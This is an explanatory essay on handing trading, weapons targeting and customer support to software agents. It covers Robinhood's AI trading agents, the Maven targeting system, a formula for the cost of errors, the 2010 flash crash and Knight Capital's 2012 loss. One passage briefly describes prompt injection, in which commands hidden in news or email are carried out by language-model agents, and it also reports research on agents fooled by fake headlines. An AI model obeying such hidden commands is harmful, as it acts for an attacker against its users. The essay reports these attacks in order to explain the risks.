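# Delegating stock trading, weapons targeting and customer service to software agents, and what happens when their assumptions are wrong

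## What has been handed to software in trading, targeting and customer support

A software agent is a program that takes in information, chooses an action, and either carries it out or proposes it to a person, without anyone dictating each step. Banks and brokerages use agents to buy and sell shares, armed forces use them to pick out places and people to attack, and companies use them to answer customers, pay refunds and change account details. Some follow rules that an engineer wrote years ago. The newer ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

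Every agent depends on assumptions, which are things that must be true of the inputs, the surroundings or the people involved for the agent to work as its builders intended. Builders state a few of these. Most go unstated because they usually hold, for example that the price feed carries real prices, that the building on the map is still a barracks, or that the person typing into the chat window owns the account. When an assumption stops holding, the agent usually keeps acting at its normal speed, but its actions are wrong.

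In finance the oldest kind of agent is the trading algorithm, a program that places or routes market orders by fixed rules or by a model fitted to past data. CME Group, which runs the large Chicago futures exchanges, defines it more broadly as "any automated order execution methodology" and adds that it needs no human intervention once deployed, though close monitoring is desirable. A pension fund selling half a million shares, for example, would push the price down if it sold them all at once, so its broker gives the order to an algorithm that sells a few hundred at a time, faster when the market is busy and slower when it is quiet. The fund has already decided to sell, and the algorithm sets only the timing and size of each trade. Other trading algorithms also decide whether to buy or sell, sometimes within milliseconds.

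Armed forces mostly use decision-support systems, which rank or recommend options that a person then approves or rejects. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single display. Commanders can ask it for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. It also suggests which unit should attack and with what munition, and an officer can accept the plan with a click.

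A language-model agent chooses its actions using a large language model that can call tools, such as a brokerage account or a customer database. If a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, for example, the model might look up the order, compare it with the refund rules in its instructions, call the payment tool and write a reply. No engineer programmed that sequence, and a differently worded complaint might have produced a different one. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, drew the same contrast for markets in a 2025 speech, *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*. She said that older algorithms are pre-programmed and have limited flexibility, whereas generative AI can go through large amounts of data and deploy trading strategies that people may not be able to follow.

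### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

Trading has the longest record of official figures. The CFTC (2019), the US regulator of futures markets, divided trading volume into automated and manual orders, counting an order as manual if a person clicked a button on a screen to place it. Compared with the previous two-year period, the automated share had risen from 45.8% to 59.5% in livestock futures, from 56.9% to 70% in base metals and from 53.5% to 67.1% in precious metals. Coal and electricity futures still traded entirely through non-electronic channels. These figures are now more than seven years old, and more recent statements are vaguer or come from narrower groups. Cook said in November 2025 that trading in many important markets is "heavily reliant on algorithms", but gave no percentage. Cocksedge reports in *Beyond the Data* that about 63% of the hedge funds that answered a 2025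 survey by the trade magazine The TRADE said they depended on algorithms for more than half of their trading.

In India, brokers' dealers handled over 60% of turnover in the cash market for shares in the 2015 financial year and about 25.1% in the 2026 financial year, according to National Stock Exchange data reported in *On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026). Part of that business went to automated systems and part went to customers who now place their own orders on their phones, so not all of the decline reflects decisions handed to software.

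Ordinary investors got access to language-model agents only in 2026. In late May, the American brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to its platform through a standard that lets an agent use outside data and services. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 by 29 September, according to the company's announcement, *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* (2026). That is about one agent account for every 190 of the 28.9 million funded customers that Robinhood (2026) counted at the end of October.

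On the same day, Robinhood presented a version built into its app for people with no technical skill. The customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, but Robinhood described the product as coming soon to eligible US customers. Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, while Robinhood said that they use its tools almost 30 million times a day. That comes to about 200 uses per account, and since the tools include dozens of sources of market data, many of those uses are probably lookups rather than trades.

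Other brokerages, including eToro, Public, Webull and Moomoo, have opened up in the same way. In a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, Moomoo's US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimated that agents could execute about 20% of the firm's trading volume by the end of 2026, though his firm sells the service. In the article's examples, customers ask agents to buy energy stocks as oil prices rise, sell an options contract once it has earned a set return, or watch the president's social-media posts for signals.

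Figures for military targeting are harder to interpret. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage, and by 2026 the system could read damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, became part of it in late 2024. According to Klare, the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and others. The closest figure for Maven's volume comes from the White House, which said on 8 April 2026 that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Commanders used Maven to choose targets in that campaign, but the figure excludes targets that Maven proposed and officers rejected, and it may include targets that people found without Maven.

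Figures for customer support come from companies, which do not all count the same thing. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, said in February 2024 that its assistant had taken two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, or 2.3 million conversations. That is one firm's statement about one month, and it is nearly three years old. A chat counted as handled by software may have ended with the problem solved, or with the customer giving up or calling the next day and reaching a person. The share of requests closed without a person is therefore an upper bound on the share that software settled, and the gap between the two depends on how a company counts customers who come back.

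### Three ways of keeping a person involved

Delegation also varies in how much control a person keeps. Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action before the agent takes it, and "on the loop" when the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt. The human is "out of the loop" when no one is watching or the action is over before anyone could react.

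Robinhood's product shows how little can separate different levels of human oversight. Customers approve each trade by default but can switch approval off at any time. If they do, they still get a notification of every trade and can intervene. The company also plans a feature called Loops, a standing instruction that the agent repeats around the clock, and it suggests running one overnight "to look for opportunities while you sleep". Customers can turn off a Loop whenever they like, but in practice nobody is overseeing it while they sleep. It is also unclear who would be responsible for any losses. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting an agent does not amount to giving financial advice and that acting on its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. That would seem to leave the loss with the customer, but the law is still developing.

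Human approval can also become less thorough without anyone changing a setting. At the rate of 340 strikes a day in Iran, a single officer reviewing every strike around the clock would have had about four minutes for each. Many officers share such work, so this figure shows the size of the job, not how long actual reviews took. The faster a system proposes targets, the more reviewers an armed force needs to give each one the same care, and speed is the main thing commanders praise in Maven. Klare writes that human officers "supposedly" review every target before an order goes out.

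### Where an assumption can fail

An agent may run in conditions its engineers didn't build or test it for. Robinhood plans to offer weekend trading in some US shares, if regulators agree. Someone who has tuned a strategy on weekday prices has assumed, probably without thinking about it, that there will be plenty of buyers whenever the agent sells. On a Saturday night there may be few, so the same program could move the price a long way with an order that went through smoothly on Wednesday.

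A trading agent's decisions depend on the information it receives. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena gave language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a stock position to manage. All three models sold everything after seeing one fake headline. They did the same when shown the fake press release that sank the share price of Emulex, an American technology company, in 2000. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published academic designs for trading agents and found none that both traces the source of a piece of news and checks it against other sources before acting. These are research designs, so the finding does not directly apply to commercial brokerages. Still, the data sources that Robinhood's agents can buy include one that detects "viral" stocks from social-media chatter, which people can easily fake.

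In war, the corresponding input is the target database, a military's official record of the people and places it considers lawful targets. Planners work from it, and an outdated entry can look exactly like a current one.

A strategy that works for one trader can fail when thousands use it, because each trader's sales lower the price for the rest. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which 400 agents made decisions the way their three models did. One fake headline crashed the price in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within a single decision cycle. Even without fake news, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash the size of the one in May 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

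Cook cites an experiment by Federal Reserve economists in which AI agents were less prone to herding than human traders. That result is compatible with the simulation's, because herding in the experiment meant ignoring one's own information and copying others, whereas the simulated agents independently drew the same conclusion from the same headline. How far the simulation applies to real markets depends on how alike the real agents are. Robinhood's customers choose among several models and write their own instructions, which should make the agents' reactions somewhat more varied, so the simulation is probably closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

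The people an agent deals with can also be hostile. A support agent that resets passwords for anyone who asks works well only if everyone who asks owns the account.

Designers often rely on a human reviewer to remedy the other failures, but this assumes that the reviewer is awake, has enough time, sees information the machine has not already filtered, and is willing to say no. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, fears that because of this bias the approval of targets "could end up just being a mere formality".

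A failure in any of these areas can look from outside like a broken program, though often the program is working as its builders intended. A faulty program does the wrong thing even with correct information, as when a bug makes it send an order twice. A sound program can still produce a wrong result if a person entered something false or failed to update a record. US officials have described the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as this second kind of failure, blaming outdated intelligence maps. To tell the two apart, one can ask what the program would have done if every input had been correct.

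Whether the fault lies in the program or its input determines what needs repair. New code won't fix an old map, and correcting one entry leaves the hundred other old entries in place. Sometimes the fault lies in both. If a system accepts a ten-year-old record without showing its age, people failed to update the record, but someone also chose to build the system without a date check. With language-model agents, program and input are hard to separate because instructions and information both arrive as text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in a news item or an email, and the model may carry it out. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which this still works against recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

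### What an error costs

For agents that act many times, a rough formula gives the size of the damage:

cost = wrong actions per minute × cost of each × minutes until someone stops it

The number of wrong actions per minute is the number of actions per minute times the error rate, the share of actions that are wrong. The error rate is the figure companies usually advertise and researchers usually measure, but it is one of four factors.

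In a hypothetical example, a software agent in customer support settles 20 refund requests a minute, normally for $50 each. It overpays by $50 in 1% of cases, losing $10 a minute. Matching its pace would take 200 clerks, each settling a request every ten minutes. If the clerks made the same mistake in 5% of cases, they would lose $50 a minute, so the agent is clearly better on an ordinary day.

Suppose someone loads a wrong price list on a Friday evening, and every refund goes out doubled. The error rate jumps from 1% to 100%, and the company loses $1,000 a minute. That comes to $5,000 if someone notices within five minutes, and $3.6 million if nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later. Two hundred clerks using the same list would have made the same mistake at first, but one of them would probably have asked why the refunds were so large. The agent's 1% error rate was accurate, but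 the company couldn't have used it to predict that weekend's losses, because it was measured on days when the agent was right to assume the price list was correct.

Speed and delay therefore matter as much as accuracy. Halving the error rate on ordinary days would have saved $5 a minute, while noticing the bad list an hour sooner would have saved $60,000. In a real case, the Emulex hoax cost the company $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, by Wang and Saxena's account, or an average of nearly $140 million for each minute that the false news stood.

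The delay includes the time it takes someone to notice the problem, work out what is happening, get the authority to act, and find a switch that works. A survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, cited by Wang and Saxena, found that 72% of US banks lacked either a kill switch for their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures. A hard limit is a cap or automatic halt that works outside the deciding program, so the program cannot override it. It shortens the delay even when no one is awake to act. In the refund example, where refunds usually total $60,000 an hour, a rule in the payment system that freezes them once the hour's total passes $90,000 would have stopped the doubled payments after 45 minutes, at a loss of $45,000.

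The limit has to be outside the model because an agent that has misread the situation will use the same misreading to decide whether to stop, and because a language model takes time to answer. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, halts and loss limits outside the model prevented both the crash caused by a fake headline and the deepening of a crash the size of 2010's. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Yet none of the 15 designs they reviewed describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model, and in the seven that released their code, nothing outside the model enforces a limit on losses or position size.

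Commercial services do better on this point. A Robinhood agent can spend only the money in its dedicated account, though this limit does little about thousands of agents selling at once. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued a non-binding briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading. It covers pre-trade controls, which check orders before they reach the exchange, and has a section on AI. ESMA wrote it partly because national supervisors had been handling these controls differently.

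The formula is only approximate, even where it applies. It treats every wrong action as equally harmful, but in a falling market each mistaken sale lowers the price of the next. Multiplication therefore tends to underestimate the damage from long failures.

This calculation does not work for a single irreversible act. If a missile hits the wrong building, stopping the system minutes later does not help the people inside, and no sensible figure can be put on the harm. Delay still matters when a target database contains a false entry, which may lead to further strikes until someone corrects it. But the harm from any one strike can be reduced only before launch, by making a wrong identification less likely and by giving the person who approves the strike enough time and information to detect one. Some acts in customer support are also irreversible, though on a smaller scale. If an agent gives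 a stranger control of someone's account, the owner may get the account back, but the stranger has already read the messages.

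## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value was briefly lost, as CNNMoney reported. No news came out that could explain the fall or the recovery. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the main official account, by the staffs of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the stock-market regulator (SEC), traces the crash to a single large sale by a trading algorithm that followed its instructions when investors were already nervous.

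The contracts being sold were E-mini futures, which are settled in cash and worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American shares, or about $55,000 each that day. Liquidity is the amount that people can buy or sell without moving the price much. One sign of it is the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second to profit from tiny price changes, holding few contracts for long.

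### From 2:32 to 3:08 in the afternoon

Investors had worried since the morning that Greece might default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow was already down 2.5% and liquidity in the E-mini had fallen by 55%, according to the timeline in The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, which follows the staff report.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market. The company owned a large portfolio of shares and wanted protection against a further fall. Selling futures provides this because the seller gains when the index drops, which offsets losses on the shares.

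The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The company had made one sale of this size in the preceding year. That time, the algorithm also took account of price and time, people did some of the trading by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought some of the first contracts. The arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and at the same time sold the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This spread the selling from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock market.

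Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders started selling what they had bought, because they avoid holding large positions. The E-mini fell 3%. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though the market had not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

Other traders then withdrew, and the high-frequency firms traded mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in roughly 15 seconds. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

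At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had built it to stop trading when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise push the E-mini's price more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day. Buyers returned and the price stabilised. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 while the price rose.

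Prices of individual shares were disrupted for longer. Many firms had paused their automated systems because prices were moving so strangely, and some market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell a share, had withdrawn. Some orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. Market makers posted these to meet a formal duty to quote and did not expect anyone to trade at them. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. At one point an Apple share traded at almost $100,000.

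Many of the sellers were ordinary investors with stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a share falls to a chosen price. Such an order guarantees a sale but not the price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of 2:40 p.m. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08 p.m., and after the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades that were "clearly erroneous".

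### Trading volume as a measure of demand

An algorithm that sells a fixed share of volume relies on trading volume as a measure of how much the market can absorb. Volume is a fair guide on most days, because heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, and 9% of the total is a modest addition. It is a poor guide when the same contracts change hands repeatedly, because each resale adds to the volume without adding anyone who wants to keep the contract.

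Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that longer-term buyers will take 1,000 contracts a minute at close to the current price. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and these buyers can absorb them all. If 50,000 trade, it sells 4,500, which is 3,500 more than they will take. This happens even if all the extra volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts around, because the program receives only the total volume.

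The program's own sales also feed the number it follows. Suppose, again with invented figures, that other business amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Then:

sales next minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × sales this minute)

If every buyer keeps the contract, *k* is 1 and the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, the pace settles at about 1,640. If *k* is above about 11, each minute's sales add enough volume to make the program sell more in the next, and the pace rises until the order is complete or something interrupts it. Traders don't resell at a constant rate, so the formula can't reproduce that afternoon's trading, but it shows why a burst of reselling speeds up a program of this kind.

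The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,600 a minute, compared with an average of 250 a minute in the earlier five-hour sale. Nobody has reported a bug in the algorithm or an error in the volume figures it used, so the fault lay in the rule someone chose for it. A second rule, to stop selling if the price fell by more than 2%, would probably have interrupted the program before the worst minute, regardless of trading volume.

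### How much the fund's order explains

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the fund sold its contracts, objected to the report the day it came out. It pointed out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million E-mini contracts, and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. CME also argued that the order was a legitimate hedge, entered in small pieces, and that other traders did not know its total size.

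CME had an interest in defending its market, but its point about rising prices is a good one. After the five-second pause, the fund sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, in roughly six minutes. This was more than twice its pace during the fall, yet the market rose. The fund's selling therefore cannot explain the crash without an explanation of why buyers were missing at 2:45 and present a minute later.

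The percentages are less convincing because they compare the order with total volume, the same misleading measure the algorithm used. If fast traders trade a contract among themselves ten times, the fund's share of volume shrinks, but someone must still be willing to keep the same number of contracts.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, could measure that willingness because they had confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. To count as an intermediary, an account had to buy and sell during the day while keeping its net holdings very small relative to its volume. They classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. The classification used only the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not change its label.

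Those 16 accounts did about 34% of all trading on the three ordinary days, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Even with the slower market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000. An order of 75,000 contracts was very large compared with these holdings. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than longer-term buyers bought, which was more than the intermediaries could have held for long. Most of the difference went to other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

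How the fund sold is also in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the fund had only posted offers and waited for buyers. That would have put less direct pressure on the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen, economists who obtained the fund's trading data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available.

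### Whether fast traders made it worse

Politicians and the press suspected the high-frequency firms of panicking or leaving the market. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by measuring, second by second, how the firms' holdings moved with prices. This relationship was the same during the crash as on the previous three days for the high-frequency firms, but it changed for the slower market makers.

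That finding doesn't rule out that the fast traders contributed to the crash, since a habit that is harmless when there are many orders in the market can do damage when there are few. Shortly before the five-second pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell further. The market makers kept theirs until after the pause. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it", because they took the available prices ahead of slower traders. In the published version, the researchers draw no causal conclusion from comparing holdings and prices, since each affects the other.

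The study and the staff report support each other less than they seem to. The regulators' staffs based part of their account of the E-mini market on an early version of the study, and all four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The trade records also leave out cancelled orders, so they could not have revealed the conduct that led to an arrest five years later.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

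Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis from London as the only employee of his own company. In April 2015 American authorities charged him with spoofing, which means giving a false picture of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how Navinder Sarao's program worked. It placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price levels above the best asking price, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too. On the days that the CFTC examined in detail, he cancelled more than 99% of them. Many other traders use programs that treat a surplus of sell orders over buy orders in the book as a sign that the price will fall, which works only if the people who placed the orders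 want to trade.

On 6 May the program ran for a total of more than four hours and 25 minutes. Its orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Under that settlement Sarao admitted the allegations and had to pay more than $38 million. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He had originally faced 22 criminal charges, which carried up to 380 years in prison. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after his "extraordinary cooperation" with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

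The admission is strong evidence that he spoofed that day, but much weaker evidence of how much his orders contributed to the crash, because defendants have reasons to settle and the official claim is itself limited. The CFTC said that he contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which contributed to the loss of liquidity, which together with other events led to the crash. When it announced the charges, the CFTC (2015) alleged that he had used the program on more than 400 trading days over five years. Only one of those days had a flash crash, so the program can't have been enough to cause one on its own.

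The timing also lends little support to the case against Sarao, who cancelled the orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steep fall began. Cancelling fake sell orders should, if anything, have eased the downward pressure on prices, though his earlier activity may already have driven some buyers away.

Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond, including orders that nobody filled. They found a growing surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, several levels away from the current price, where Sarao's would have been. But across a sample of days, a surplus that far away had almost no relationship with how prices moved next. They concluded that his spoofing was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and that the staff report's explanation fitted the data. Their simulation of a large sale in a thin market also produced a crash without any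 spoofing. They acknowledge that the simulation shows only one way the crash could have happened, and that they can't rule out that some firms' algorithms tracked the distant orders and stopped trading because of them.

Aldrich and colleagues also found that, as the crash began, reports of trades in SPY arrived later and later, so traders saw increasingly outdated prices. Other accounts had missed this. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. The five-second pause in the E-mini came at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two brought buyers back. The delays may also have been only a result of the frantic trading. The regulators' staffs did not think late data was the main cause, and Aldrich and colleagues called their finding preliminary.

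### Price bands for single shares

When the report came out, Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) called for trading pauses and limits on price moves, which work even without agreement on the cause.

The SEC had already approved a simple trading halt for individual shares in June 2010. If a large company's share price moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange stopped trading the share for five minutes. Because the halt began only after the price had moved, an absurd trade could still go through and trigger it. A separate measure, the Market Access Rule of November 2010, required brokers to check orders before they reached an exchange.

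In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a better system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, and the SEC approved a trial on 31 May 2012. It blocks trades in a share at prices outside a band around the share's average price over the past five minutes. For most large companies, during most of the day, the band extends 5% above and below that average. Smaller companies and very cheap shares have wider bands. If sellers offer a share at the bottom of its band and buyers do not take up those offers within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

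Accenture was trading at about $40 before its collapse, so the bottom of a 5% band would have been near $38, and a sale at one cent would have been impossible. The band is a hard limit, but it follows the average price, so a share can still fall a long way over several minutes. It also does not cover futures, so the fund could have sold its 75,000 E-minis in the same way, and the band would have limited only the prices of the shares that fell as a result.

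On 24 August 2015, a wave of selling at the opening set off more than 1,200 pauses under the system, many of them in exchange-traded funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so pauses in those shares made the fund harder to value and discouraged the traders who normally keep its price in line with the value of its holdings. The price bands prevented penny trades, but so many separate pauses caused a new problem, and the exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause.

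Recent assessments are more favourable, although they come from the people who run the system. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* reviewed trading in 2025 and found no need to adjust the bands. That review can show whether the bands suit ordinary conditions, but it offers little evidence of how they would perform in a crash like that of 2010, because none occurred that year.

Exchanges are preparing to trade shares overnight, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. In 2026 the SEC approved extending the bands to those hours. The exchanges don't yet have the data to set the overnight bands properly, so the LULD Plan starts with temporary limits based on those that some private trading venues already use at night. The exchanges will study how prices move overnight and then propose new limits.

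## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading in 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, traded 397 million shares that neither the firm nor its customers wanted. Knight took 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The program was running code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, unlike the fund's algorithm in the 2010 crash, which followed a rule that someone had chosen for it.

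The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order settling the agency's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but Knight Capital Group (2012) had also blamed newly installed trading software the day after the accident.

### How 212 orders became millions

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares, some of it for brokers that serve ordinary investors. Its router, a program called SMARS, took in customers' orders, known as parent orders, and sent them on to exchanges, often in pieces known as child orders. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, for example, the router might send a child order for 300 to one exchange and one for 200 to another, and continue until it had bought all 1,000. It needed a running count of the shares bought to stop at the right total.

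An old function in the router, Power Peg, once had such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg could no longer use it. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards, and because no orders used it, the defect did no harm for seven years.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange created a programme for the orders of ordinary investors. It was due to start on 1 August, only a month after its approval (Gandel, 2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*). Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part, and intended this code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code the router runs. "Yes" now meant the exchange's programme on a server with the new code, but still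 meant Power Peg on a server with the old code.

Knight installed the new code in stages starting on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No one else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Reusing the flag was safe only if all eight servers had the new code, and keeping Power Peg was safe only if no order could activate it.

On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for every parent order it received, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

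The defective code processed 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares per customer order. The SEC (2013) wrote in its press release that the router had sent more than 4 million orders, but in the settlement 4 million is the number of completed trades, and the number of orders is given only as "millions". The number of trades is the more reliable figure, because one order can result in several trades or in none.

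### What the trades cost

By the time the router stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks (its long position). It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other stocks (its short position) and now had to buy them back. The two positions nearly balanced, so a general rise or fall in the market would have done limited damage. The bigger problem was that Knight had moved the prices of individual stocks against itself. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Shares in Wizzard Software, a small company, rose from $3.50 at the previous night's close to above $14.

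Much of the loss came from closing these positions. Knight's buying had pushed prices up, and *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported that the firm appeared to have lost its money when it sold the overvalued shares back at lower prices. Knight had closed the whole position by the next day. It first estimated the loss at $440 million, but in October it put the direct loss at $461.1 million and took a further charge of $143 million for damage to its brand and competitive position (Associated Press, 2012).

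Knight's direct loss averaged just over $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. In terms of the cost formula, Knight made about 89,000 unwanted trades a minute, at an average cost of about $115 each. Nobody could have calculated that average at the time, because it depended on the prices at which Knight would later close its positions. The $10 million therefore includes losses that came after the router had stopped.

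The loss would have been smaller if the exchange had cancelled more of the trades. It found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. In a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, welcomed the clear cancellation rules that exchanges had adopted after the 2010 crash and credited the new trading halts with limiting the disruption. Clear rules protect people who traded with Knight in good faith, but they left Knight with most of its mistaken trades.

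Goldman Sachs was luckier in 2013, when a software error sent out options orders priced at $1. The bank could have lost $500 million, but exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades and it lost about $38 million, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

Knight's shares fell 32% on the day of the accident and 63% the day after. Six investors then rescued Knight with $400 million in return for about 73% of the firm, according to A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle*. In July 2013 Knight merged with one of them, the trading firm Getco.

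### Ninety-seven emails and a failed repair

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 emails about a router error described as "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, meant for early trading, had triggered the emails, but the cause was the same faulty installation. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even someone who did might have found "disabled" reassuring, since Knight had stopped using Power Peg years before.

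When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in Knight's 33 Account. This account temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, so the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. It had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

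Knight's final positions, long and short combined, totaled about $6.65 billion, or nearly $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that average pace, a $2 million limit that could stop the router would have stopped it within the first second. A limit that low might also have interrupted trading on normal days, because the account had other uses, but a $500 million limit would still have stopped the router in less than four minutes.

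The router had one price check, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price. It did not apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the day's first auction.

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They apparently suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders that reached those servers then activated Power Peg there too. The SEC does not say when the engineers removed the code, so the share of the loss this caused is unknown. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the unwanted trades whatever their cause, but Knight had given its engineers no guidance on when to do that.

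### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010 to prevent accidents like this one. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Their automatic checks must reject any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, that seems to be a duplicate, or whose price or size looks wrong. With few exceptions, the broker must control the checks itself. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

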